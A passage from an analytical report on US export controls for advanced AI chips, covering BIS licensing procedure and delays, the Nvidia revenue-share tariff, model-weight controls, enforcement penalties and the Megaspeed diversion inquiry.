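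The new license requirements for Malaysia and the four other countries with a diversion risk are a conventional use of ECRA, because they depend on where the chip is going. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security advisor. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion, with measures ranging from new license requirements to restrictions on U.S. imports from their countries.

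The rule also addresses chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. BIS gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based somewhere to which AI chips can't be exported without a license.

The rule has quickly affected how the industry treats Chinese customers. Nvidia warned its customers about the legal risk of serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. The threshold and the method of adding up sites are obvious candidates for change.

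### Model weights and published models

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. ECRA covers software and technology as well as physical goods, so BIS can treat sending a file of weights abroad as an export. BIS adopted this reading in January 2025, when its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a license requirement for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced the requirement and removed it in November 2026. ECRA itself did not change, so a later administration could bring the requirement back.

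Even that control would have done little about foreigners who only use an American model. Someone in Beijing who questions a chatbot over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. Under BIS's old view of hosted software, this is not an export, and neither is renting a chip.

Published models are outside BIS's reach because the EAR generally exclude information and software that anyone can obtain freely. In 2025, BIS likewise limited its control on model weights to closed models. A developer might have needed a license to send a closed model's weights to one foreign company, but not to post an equally capable model for anyone to download.

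BIS wrote this exclusion into its own regulations and could try to narrow it, but doing so would raise a constitutional objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer of open models would argue that weights deserve the same protection. The government could reply that people read source code to learn how a program works, but can learn very little from reading billions of numbers. A license requirement also could not recall copies already on computers abroad.

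### The safety of a training run

Export-control law gives BIS hardly any say over how carefully an American company trains a model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards that a governance system might encourage, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, using methods to align and control the model, watching for illicit requests, and letting the government test the model before release. A developer can neglect all of these without exporting anything, and no plausible reading of ECRA would allow BIS to order an American laboratory to adopt them.

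BIS has more influence abroad. If a foreign data center needs a license for its chips, BIS could make safety testing a condition of the license, much as it already requires some buyers to screen their remote customers. The condition would have to serve national security or foreign policy, purposes broad enough to cover the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But it would apply only to license holders abroad, and the leading American developers train many of their models in the United States.

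Export licenses are also poorly suited to governing frontier AI because they apply to shipments. Ball argues for regulating the company that develops frontier AI, including its internal practices and all its models, because individual models change too quickly. BIS can check after a shipment whether the buyer is keeping to the license conditions, but it has no continuing relationship with the developer like the one a bank regulator has with a bank.

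### The ban on charging for a license

ECRA also provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China, if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports that former officials pointed to the ban on fees, while a BIS official noted that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. The White House said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality, according to Gulf Today's opinion piece *Trump's deal puts our national security on sale* (2025).

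In December 2025 Trump announced a 25 percent share for the more powerful H200, and this time the administration set up a procedure to collect it. A BIS rule of January 2026 required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they went to China. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so the chips now had to enter the United States first. A presidential proclamation then put a 25 percent tariff on these imports. It exempted chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and public agencies, among other uses, so the tariff falls mainly, and perhaps only, on chips bound for China. The government collects the money as an import duty, and the BIS rule does not mention the payment.

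Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group and wants companies or states to sue, argues that the payment is still the price of a license and that the government has merely changed where it collects the money. The Congressional Research Service says only that the words "in connection with" are arguably broad enough to cover a fee that the government imposes under another statute. Defenders of the arrangement could answer that the tariff might also apply to some chips used in the United States, and that chips made in American factories could go to China without being subject to it. The researchers found no court decision interpreting the ban.

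The tariff also raises a difficulty under its own statute, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The proclamation cited American dependence on foreign chips, but a tariff that exempts most chips for American use does little to reduce that dependence. The government also requires the China-bound chips to enter the country and then taxes them as imports. Defenders can point out that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents under Section 232, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may have weakened that deference.

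The Constitution also forbids any tax or duty on exports. Congress could repeal the ban on license fees, but it could not authorize an export tax. The Supreme Court has applied the prohibition to charges closely tied to exporting, such as taxes on insurance for export shipments. It allows fees that pay for a government service, but a charge of a quarter of a chip's value bears no obvious relation to the cost of reviewing an application. Dong acknowledges that the prohibition may not cover the H20, which can go straight from Taiwan to China. The H200 must first come to the United States for testing, which lets the government tax it as an import but also strengthens the argument that the charge is an export tax.

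In December 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described a closed interview with Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to Meeks, Teter had warned Nvidia that there was no legal basis for handing profits directly to the government, and the administration devised the tariff afterwards (*Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, in the newsletter The Intellectualist, 2026). *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Meeks accused those involved of trying to do "something illegal". This is a political opponent's account of what a witness said in private, but if accurate, it supports the view that the tariff replaced a forbidden fee.

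A court may never decide the matter. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licenses. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, such as rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, AI developers whose Chinese competitors get better chips, and states that collect less tax from Nvidia. The Congressional Research Service says it is uncertain who would have the legal right to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, citing the ban on fees, but they asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to end the arrangement.

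### The statutes BIS borrows

The tariff is one of several cases in which the government turned to another law because ECRA did not cover what it wanted to do. The Defense Production Act let BIS collect information from AI developers in the United States, but that power did not extend to changing how they train models. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), whose emergency powers kept the export rules in force before ECRA, offered a way to reach chips in American data centers. In January 2024 BIS used it to propose that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those that train large models. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later.

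Powers taken from other laws come with conditions designed for other purposes. To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency and renew it every year, and Section 232 requires an investigation into imports. Courts can also read these laws narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. A program that relies on a broad reading of an emergency power can therefore lose its legal basis. BIS also loses some independence, because the president issues emergency declarations and tariff proclamations, and a later president can withdraw them without asking Congress.

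## How a license application for AI chips is decided

The seller in the earlier example must apply to BIS for a license to ship its AI chips to Malaysia. The procedure is much the same for AI chips as for machine tools. It dates from a 1995 executive order, whose deadlines Congress later wrote into ECRA.

### The first nine days

In the application, the seller describes the chips, their quantity and value, the buyer and the intended use. The review period starts when BIS registers the application in its processing system, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on license processing. If BIS returns an application because something essential is missing, a resubmission counts as a new application and the review period starts over.

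BIS then has nine days for a first review. It can approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it because the sale needs no license, or refer it to other departments. Exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* complained that BIS took a long time to assign a licensing officer to their applications.

An officer can check the classification of a standard Nvidia chip by multiplying two numbers from the datasheet, but checking a custom chip may take an engineer who can read its design. An engineer is also more likely to notice when an order does not fit the project, such as when a buyer wants 4,000 chips for a building with enough power for 1,000. Some exporters in the CSIS survey thought BIS had too few people with semiconductor expertise.

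For the Malaysian sale, the harder questions are about the buyer. BIS has to consider how reliable each party is and review the available intelligence. The officer would want to know who owns the operator, whether the chips it bought earlier are still in its racks, and which Chinese companies rent from it. The seller may not know the answers. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a press release about normally confidential license records, the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Nvidia of asking to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for sales to China.

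BIS can have officials check on a buyer before it decides on a license application. It completed 54 of these pre-license checks for goods of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is fewer than one for every 500 applications.

### When the departments disagree

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application, though each may leave certain types to BIS. The main official reason for controlling AI chips is "regional stability", which concerns both Defense and State. Energy is mostly concerned with nuclear weapons. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department must cite a legal basis if it recommends denial. If a department does not answer in time, BIS assumes it has no objection.

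Four expert groups help the departments with these recommendations. The groups cover missiles, nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. The regulation names no such group for advanced computing, so none clearly covers a large sale to a commercial AI developer unless someone suspects a link to weapons. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that Congress's auditors criticized how BIS communicates with the other departments about licenses.

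If the departments disagree, the case goes to a series of committees:

| Step | Days allowed | Total days so far |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and its vote | 5 + 11 | 69 |
| Appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, and its vote | 5 + 11 | 85 |
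| Appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the limit within which BIS must settle an application or refer it to the president. The chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce official, hears the departments and then decides alone, so Commerce can at first approve a sale that the other three oppose. To appeal, a department needs the signature of an official whose post requires Senate confirmation. The advisory committee and the review board decide by majority vote, so the other departments can outvote Commerce there.

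An application can take much longer than 90 days without breaking the rule. The count pauses while BIS waits for the applicant's answers or negotiates conditions, during a pre-license check, and while diplomats seek another government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. The regulation also sets no penalty if BIS misses the limit. A seller is unlikely to be able to force a decision in court, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual judicial review.

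The procedure also has no remedy when BIS's own leaders hold up a case, because other departments can appeal only after BIS makes a decision. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be waiting at the final approval stage for guidance from the bureau's leaders. In a July letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the Operating Committee and the advisory committee were still meeting regularly.

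### Denials, conditions and quantities

Before denying an application, BIS sends the seller a notice that gives the legal basis, as much of its reasoning as national security allows, and any changes that might allow it to approve the sale. The seller has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the seller can then appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS.

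A license covers the parties and uses in the application and a fixed quantity of goods, generally for four years. The exporter must tell the buyer about any conditions and is responsible for most of them. BIS can revoke the license without notice, and a false statement in the application makes the license void from the start.

In January 2026 BIS began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, having in effect presumed denial before then. Applicants had to meet the testing and customer-screening requirements described earlier and show that the exports would not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

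The committee's records show how BIS used this discretion. By May 11, 2026, it had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had requested, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Of the nine approvals EconoTimes lists, seven are for exactly 75,000 chips, for buyers as different as Alibaba, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou. BIS seems to have applied a standard ceiling instead of working out what each buyer needed. The ceiling was loose, since Tencent and ByteDance each received approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD through a subsidiary.

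### How long a license takes

BIS handled 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023 and denied 2 percent of them, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report. It approved 85 percent, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from spring 2026. It presumably returned most of the rest. In calendar 2025 it processed about 30,500 applications.

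Estimates of the waiting time vary widely. The first three rows below are official averages. The fourth is based on data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members. The last two come from surveys by CSIS and the US-China Business Council. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) describes the results of both surveys.

| Period | Licenses covered | Waiting time |
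|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | All applications processed | 38 days on average |
| 2024 | All applications processed | 60 days on average |
| 2025 | All applications processed | 62 days on average |
| First half of 2025 | Chip companies' exports to allied countries | 76 days on average |
| January to March 2026 | 31 exporters, about two-thirds of them in semiconductors | Average above 180 days at 56 percent of companies |
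| July 2026 | 31 companies in technology, energy, health care and other industries | Licenses pending for one to two years at 31 percent of companies |

Warren contrasts the 38 days of 2023 with the 62 days of 2025 and blames the current leadership. But the annual report with the 2025 figure also lists 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came before President Trump returned to office. The 2024 figure is hard to check because BIS had not published its annual report for that year when Warren wrote. One likely cause of the earlier slowdown is the growing use of controls on China and Russia, which added to the bureau's workload.

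The chip industry's 76-day figure covers a narrower set of cases than the 38-day average for all goods. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that chips going to allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the recipient is on a blacklist. If so, these cases are unusual and might take longer in any year, and comparing the two figures exaggerates the slowdown.

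The official averages can understate waits because they count only applications that BIS has finished. Suppose BIS decides 90 easy cases in 30 days each and leaves ten hard ones undecided for two years. Until it decides those ten, it can report an average of 30 days. This could explain why the official average barely changed in 2025 while many companies reported waits of six months or more.

Both surveys were small and went to companies with an interest in faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. In the CSIS survey, companies that named China as a primary market reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, but the second group had only seven companies. There is no official average review time for 2026 yet. Nvidia said in November that the review and licensing of its H200 sales had taken more than half a year.

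### The 2025 pause and personal review

Shortly after the Trump administration took office, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing. Bloomberg reported, based on one person's account and photographs of an officer's written procedures, that the pause lasted months and was in force in March 2025. In August, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stalled, although BIS was still issuing some licenses, especially for allied countries. One US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. In September, The Wire China put the backlog at tens of thousands of applications.

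The administration's defenders offer two practical explanations for the lower output. Bloomberg's sources said that BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025 than in 2024. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said that applications had fallen by 15 percent and that a 43-day government shutdown had cost time. Those 43 days are 12 percent of the year. If BIS did no licensing work during the shutdown and did not catch up afterward, the two causes together would account for the whole drop:

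0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 0.75

This is the most favorable case for BIS, because the agency claims only that the shutdown "slowed" reviews. The shutdown came in the last quarter, so it cannot explain delays in the spring and summer. The delays may also have caused some of the drop in applications, since several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain sales.

The same figures suggest that the backlog was in the thousands. If BIS kept up with demand in 2024, it received about 34,600 applications in 2025 and left roughly 4,000 undecided. For 20,000 to have been waiting in September, BIS would have had to decide very few applications for most of the year and then decide most of the year's total in the final months, which included the shutdown.

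The more serious dispute is over who made the decisions. By regulation, the under secretary settles appeals but has no defined role in other license cases, and earlier under secretaries rarely weighed in on them. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, under secretary since March 2025, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license and had a computer system for doing so. They also said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded to make the final decision. When chip companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a license approved.

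BIS decided about 120 applications per working day in 2025, so Kessler cannot be studying every one. Even at four minutes each, they would fill eight hours. But if staff must wait for clearance from the bureau's leadership, even routine cases can be delayed. Reuters's sources said that staff also had trouble getting approval from Kessler's office to attend meetings with other agencies, which the licensing procedure relies on.

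According to people familiar with the remarks, Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the agency's statistics showed no change in how it issued licenses. The person familiar with operations called the accounts of that meeting and of Lutnick's role false, and denied that closer control had caused a backlog. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that, according to their sources, Lutnick also stalled curbs on Nvidia's sales to China that Trump had approved three times. That report is consistent with the claim that chip decisions waited for Lutnick, although the dispute was not about a license.

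The White House defends closer control as a deliberate policy. A spokesman said that the days of "rubberstamping" decisions with serious security implications were over. In support, BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. On an annual basis, that is a fall of about 96 percent. This is a real change for blacklisted companies, but it does not justify delaying ordinary exports to Canada or Japan.

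### Licensing as a tool of AI policy

A license lets the government set terms that would be hard to write into a general rule. In 2025 the government approved chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on condition that each dollar spent there was matched by investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of under secretary in Trump's first term, prefers confidential requirements negotiated case by case to the Biden administration's country limits, and considers the negotiated requirements stricter. Officials would have to weigh a safety-testing condition against demands such as investment, and those who want investment may accept weaker safety or security terms to get it.

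License conditions can also end after the chips have arrived. Under the EAR, they stop binding a foreign buyer once the same goods can be shipped without a license, unless they would apply even without one. When BIS exempted approved Emirati companies from the license requirement in July 2026, some conditions on their earlier purchases may have lapsed, except where the new rule or a separate agreement preserved them.

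Applications also show BIS who wants advanced chips, how many they want and what for, before the chips leave the seller. The 3.4 million chips requested for China indicate demand there better than sales figures do, because the controls reduce sales.

Individual review poorly suits an industry in which Nvidia releases a new generation of data-center chips about every year. A six-month wait can take up much of the time when a chip is most valuable. The company also cannot plan around a decision that depends on unpublished guidance or one official's attention. The license requirements that the Bureau of Industry and Security added for five countries in November 2026 will increase the caseload.

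Outsiders have little way to judge the decisions because license records are confidential. The House committee called its November release the most detailed disclosure in ECRA's history. The committee drew attention to approvals for Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

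A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on license applications involving companies on its Entity List and its Military End-User List, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The Pentagon's list is separate, so these reports could omit a license for chips going to a company that appears only there.

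## How BIS enforces the chip rules, and the Megaspeed case

Exporters describe their sales to BIS when they apply for a license, but smugglers either don't apply or name a false buyer. Export Enforcement's investigators therefore have to learn of these sales from competitors' tips, intelligence reports, customs filings and banks' reports of suspicious payments.

Customs filings are the most systematic of these sources, but they cover AI chips poorly. A company that ships controlled goods from the United States must file an electronic declaration giving their classification, value and recipient. A shipment from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia requires no such filing, even though the foreign direct product rule puts the chips under BIS's jurisdiction. To trace those chips, BIS needs the seller's records or the help of a foreign customs service.

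### Warning the seller

BIS tries to get sellers to stop suspicious orders themselves. Its "Know Your Customer" guidance lists red flags, such as a buyer who will not say what the goods are for, or who offers cash for something that companies usually finance. In May 2025 BIS added red flags for AI chips, such as a customer who cannot confirm that its data center has enough power and cooling to run what it is ordering.

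A seller who ignores a red flag may be unable to plead ignorance later. BIS also warns companies that "self-blinding", or taking steps to avoid bad information, can increase a penalty. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks cited that warning in a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department about chips bound for Southeast Asia that had allegedly gone to China. They argued that Nvidia could not delegate its duty to check its customers.

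BIS can stop a particular trade at once by sending the seller an "is informed" letter, which requires the seller to get a license for a certain product or customer and takes effect without a published rule. BIS used such a letter in August 2022 to halt Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China, six weeks before the first chip rules came out. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and the public usually learns of it only if that company discloses it.

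### Visiting the buyer

Export control officers at American embassies and consulates make many of BIS's checks on buyers, but there have been only about a dozen of them worldwide. In 2024, one officer based in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. Congress has since funded more agents.

The officers also need the host government's permission. China's Ministry of Commerce often delayed visits, and in October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to pressure governments that do this. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which ends the use of license exceptions for exports to that buyer. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List.

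A dishonest buyer can prepare for an inspection. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, but not the company itself, with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors alleged that the group had set out dummy servers to deceive people who came to check on the real ones.

### Adding names to the Entity List

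The Entity List lets BIS act against a company abroad that it cannot easily fine. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. To add a company, it needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to show that the company broke any rule.

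BIS added more than 400 organizations to the list in 2023. Additions nearly stopped after President Trump and President Xi agreed on a trade truce in October 2025. The timing suggests that the administration was avoiding a step that China would resent, although the truce does not explain why BIS would leave companies in Singapore or Malaysia off the list. The next additions to attract wide attention were seven companies in Southeast Asia, added on November 23, 2026.

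A long pause in updates weakens the list because smugglers can form new companies quickly. A seller who checks a new customer against the list finds no match if BIS has not updated it since the customer was founded.

### Fines and prosecutions

BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, generally without having to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was willful and can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS's agents can investigate crimes and make arrests, but only the Justice Department can prosecute.

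Four settlements since 2023 show how widely the penalties vary:

| Company | Year | Goods and buyer | Value of the sales | BIS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | Hard drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million |
| GlobalFoundries | 2024 | Silicon wafers for an affiliate of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC | $17.1 million | $500,000 |
| Cadence | 2025 | Chip-design tools for the National University of Defense Technology | About $45 million | $95 million |
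| Applied Materials | 2026 | Chipmaking equipment for SMIC | About $126 million | $252 million |

GlobalFoundries paid about 3 percent of the value of its shipments, partly because the company itself had reported them to BIS. Seagate paid 27 percent. The two penalties under the second Trump administration were each about twice the value of the sales. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and paid BIS and the Justice Department a total of more than $140 million.

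In a joint statement of November 17, 2026, published by the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce and Justice Departments claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties "over the Biden administration". They gave no amounts or dates. The Seagate penalty dates from the Biden administration, so an eighteen-fold increase over that whole term would require at least:

18 × $300 million = $5.4 billion

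The departments were more likely comparing shorter periods. Penalties have clearly risen, but a few large cases can change a year's total, so that total is a poor measure of how much smuggling BIS catches.

None of the four companies sold smuggled AI chips. They are established businesses that keep records and want to keep exporting, so BIS can find them and they have reason to settle. A company that exists only to resell chips can close before BIS fines it. The think tank CSIS found in 2026 that fines had risen while BIS's outreach to companies slowed. That combination is awkward for an agency that relies on voluntary compliance, because outreach might have kept goods from leaving, while a fine comes after they have left.

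Criminal cases are the main threat to the smugglers themselves. According to the joint statement, six investigations under the second Trump administration have led to charges against 17 defendants, involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. But the government's sales policy may complicate the trials. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, the former prosecutor Aaron Zelinsky says the government is "sending mixed messages" about the importance of export controls. Liz Cannon, who once supervised such cases at the Justice Department, suggests prosecutors might have to call a Commerce licensing officer as a witness to address the president's comments.

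### What Megaspeed might have done wrong

The hardest test of these methods so far is the case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. American investigators suspected it of passing chips on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

Megaspeed would have broken the rules if it had shipped the chips to China without a license, but not just by renting them to Chinese customers, because BIS did not generally restrict remote access until November 2026. To establish an illegal shipment, investigators had to find out whether the chips were still where Megaspeed said they were.

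Ownership could also matter, because the October 2023 rule covered Chinese-owned buyers in Singapore too. BIS later listed "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). 7Road is a Chinese video-game company that Megaspeed separated from in 2023. Nvidia could sell to Megaspeed without a license if the separation was genuine, but if a Chinese company still controlled Megaspeed, the original sales may have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia.

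### The inquiry and its transfer

The joint statement gives the firmest account of the inquiry, although its purpose was to defend both departments. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then "took the lead role" in a criminal investigation.

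The departments did not say when the transfer happened. They also did not mention that Nvidia had contacted the investigators, which the New York Times reported on November 9, 2026, citing unnamed officials. According to the Times, Nvidia's general counsel told BIS officials by email in August 2025 that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) identifies which parts of the story rely on unnamed sources.

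The investigators' work stopped suddenly late in 2025, according to the Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The Times's sources said Commerce paused at the request of the Justice Department, which was running its own criminal inquiry. Prosecutors often ask a civil agency to pause so that it does not interfere with witnesses or evidence. The Slashdot headline and Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) both link the halt to Nvidia's intervention, but Nvidia had an ordinary reason to contact the investigators, who had asked it for records three months earlier.

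The claim that Kessler gave permission is more troubling. If it is true, the head of BIS let a major license applicant approach investigators about a case that concerned its own sales. Kessler oversees both licensing and enforcement, and in the same month the administration was arranging for Nvidia to sell the H20 to China. Commerce officials deny that senior officials interfered in the case or told investigators to share information with Nvidia (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Kessler's reported instruction to his staff supports that denial. Without the emails, an outsider cannot tell whether Nvidia's lawyer described the permission accurately.

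Singapore's government has separately complained that it received "limited information or assistance" after asking the United States for help in September 2025, according to a Washington Post report cited by Public Trust Tracker. Singaporean police had joined the American agents on their visit three months before that request. BIS needs that kind of cooperation to make any check abroad, so a frustrated partner could make later cases harder.

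### Seventeen months before a blacklisting

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. An earlier listing would have applied to every seller of American technology, including server makers and dealers in used equipment, while Nvidia's decision applied only to its own sales.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months. He also said, "Commerce has the pen".

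Formally, those departments might not have needed Commerce's agreement. State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the five votes on the End-User Review Committee if the Treasury took part in the case. Without the Treasury, they would have had two of four, which is not a majority. The Trade Representative has no vote. Even with a majority, they would have relied on Commerce to carry out the decision, because Commerce chairs the committee and BIS drafts and publishes the rule, which appears to be what Bessent meant by the pen.

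Bessent is not a neutral witness, because the Treasury was taking over part of chip policy from Commerce at the time. But according to Public Trust Tracker, President Trump conceded on November 16, while defending Lutnick, that "he might have delayed it". Commerce could argue that a listing would have alerted the suspects in a criminal case, but that argument is weak for the period after June 2025, because federal agents had by then visited the company's premises and questioned its chief executive.

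On November 23, 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, with a presumption that it will deny any license application to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not claim that any diversion had taken place. The legal standard required only such a risk, so BIS could probably have made the same finding much earlier.

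### Jensen Huang's resignation and testimony

In October 2025, the *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies get around US export controls. Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

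On December 1, Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours behind closed doors. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, compares Huang's prepared statement with lawmakers' accounts of his answers. In the statement, Jensen Huang wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang confidential information. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Jensen Huang admitted under oath during the questioning that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China".

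Meeks's sentence does not mention Megaspeed. Prosecutors had already charged people in other smuggling cases, so Huang could accept that some chips had reached China and still maintain that Megaspeed had not sent them. The Republican majority's summary reveals more about Nvidia's own controls. According to the summary, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company or why it had stopped selling to it. Someone else at Nvidia may know, and the sales records should show how many chips were sold.

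Nvidia responds that the government never formally warned it. The company points out that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, when Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and BIS had sent no "is informed" letter about it. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed a month after investigators asked for the sales records, so it may have taken the request as an informal warning. The government had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. If BIS had sent a letter then, Nvidia would have needed a license for each further sale, but the letter might have revealed the investigation.

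Both parties are now pursuing this point. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Huang answered lawmakers' questions again on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). Nvidia has also received subpoenas in criminal smuggling cases, as a witness rather than the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

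### The claim that cases "died inside Commerce"

The most serious allegation, which extends well beyond Megaspeed, is that Lutnick and his deputies impeded investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling. On December 3, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quoted a former official who said "cases died inside Commerce". According to Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025. Investigators reportedly became so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

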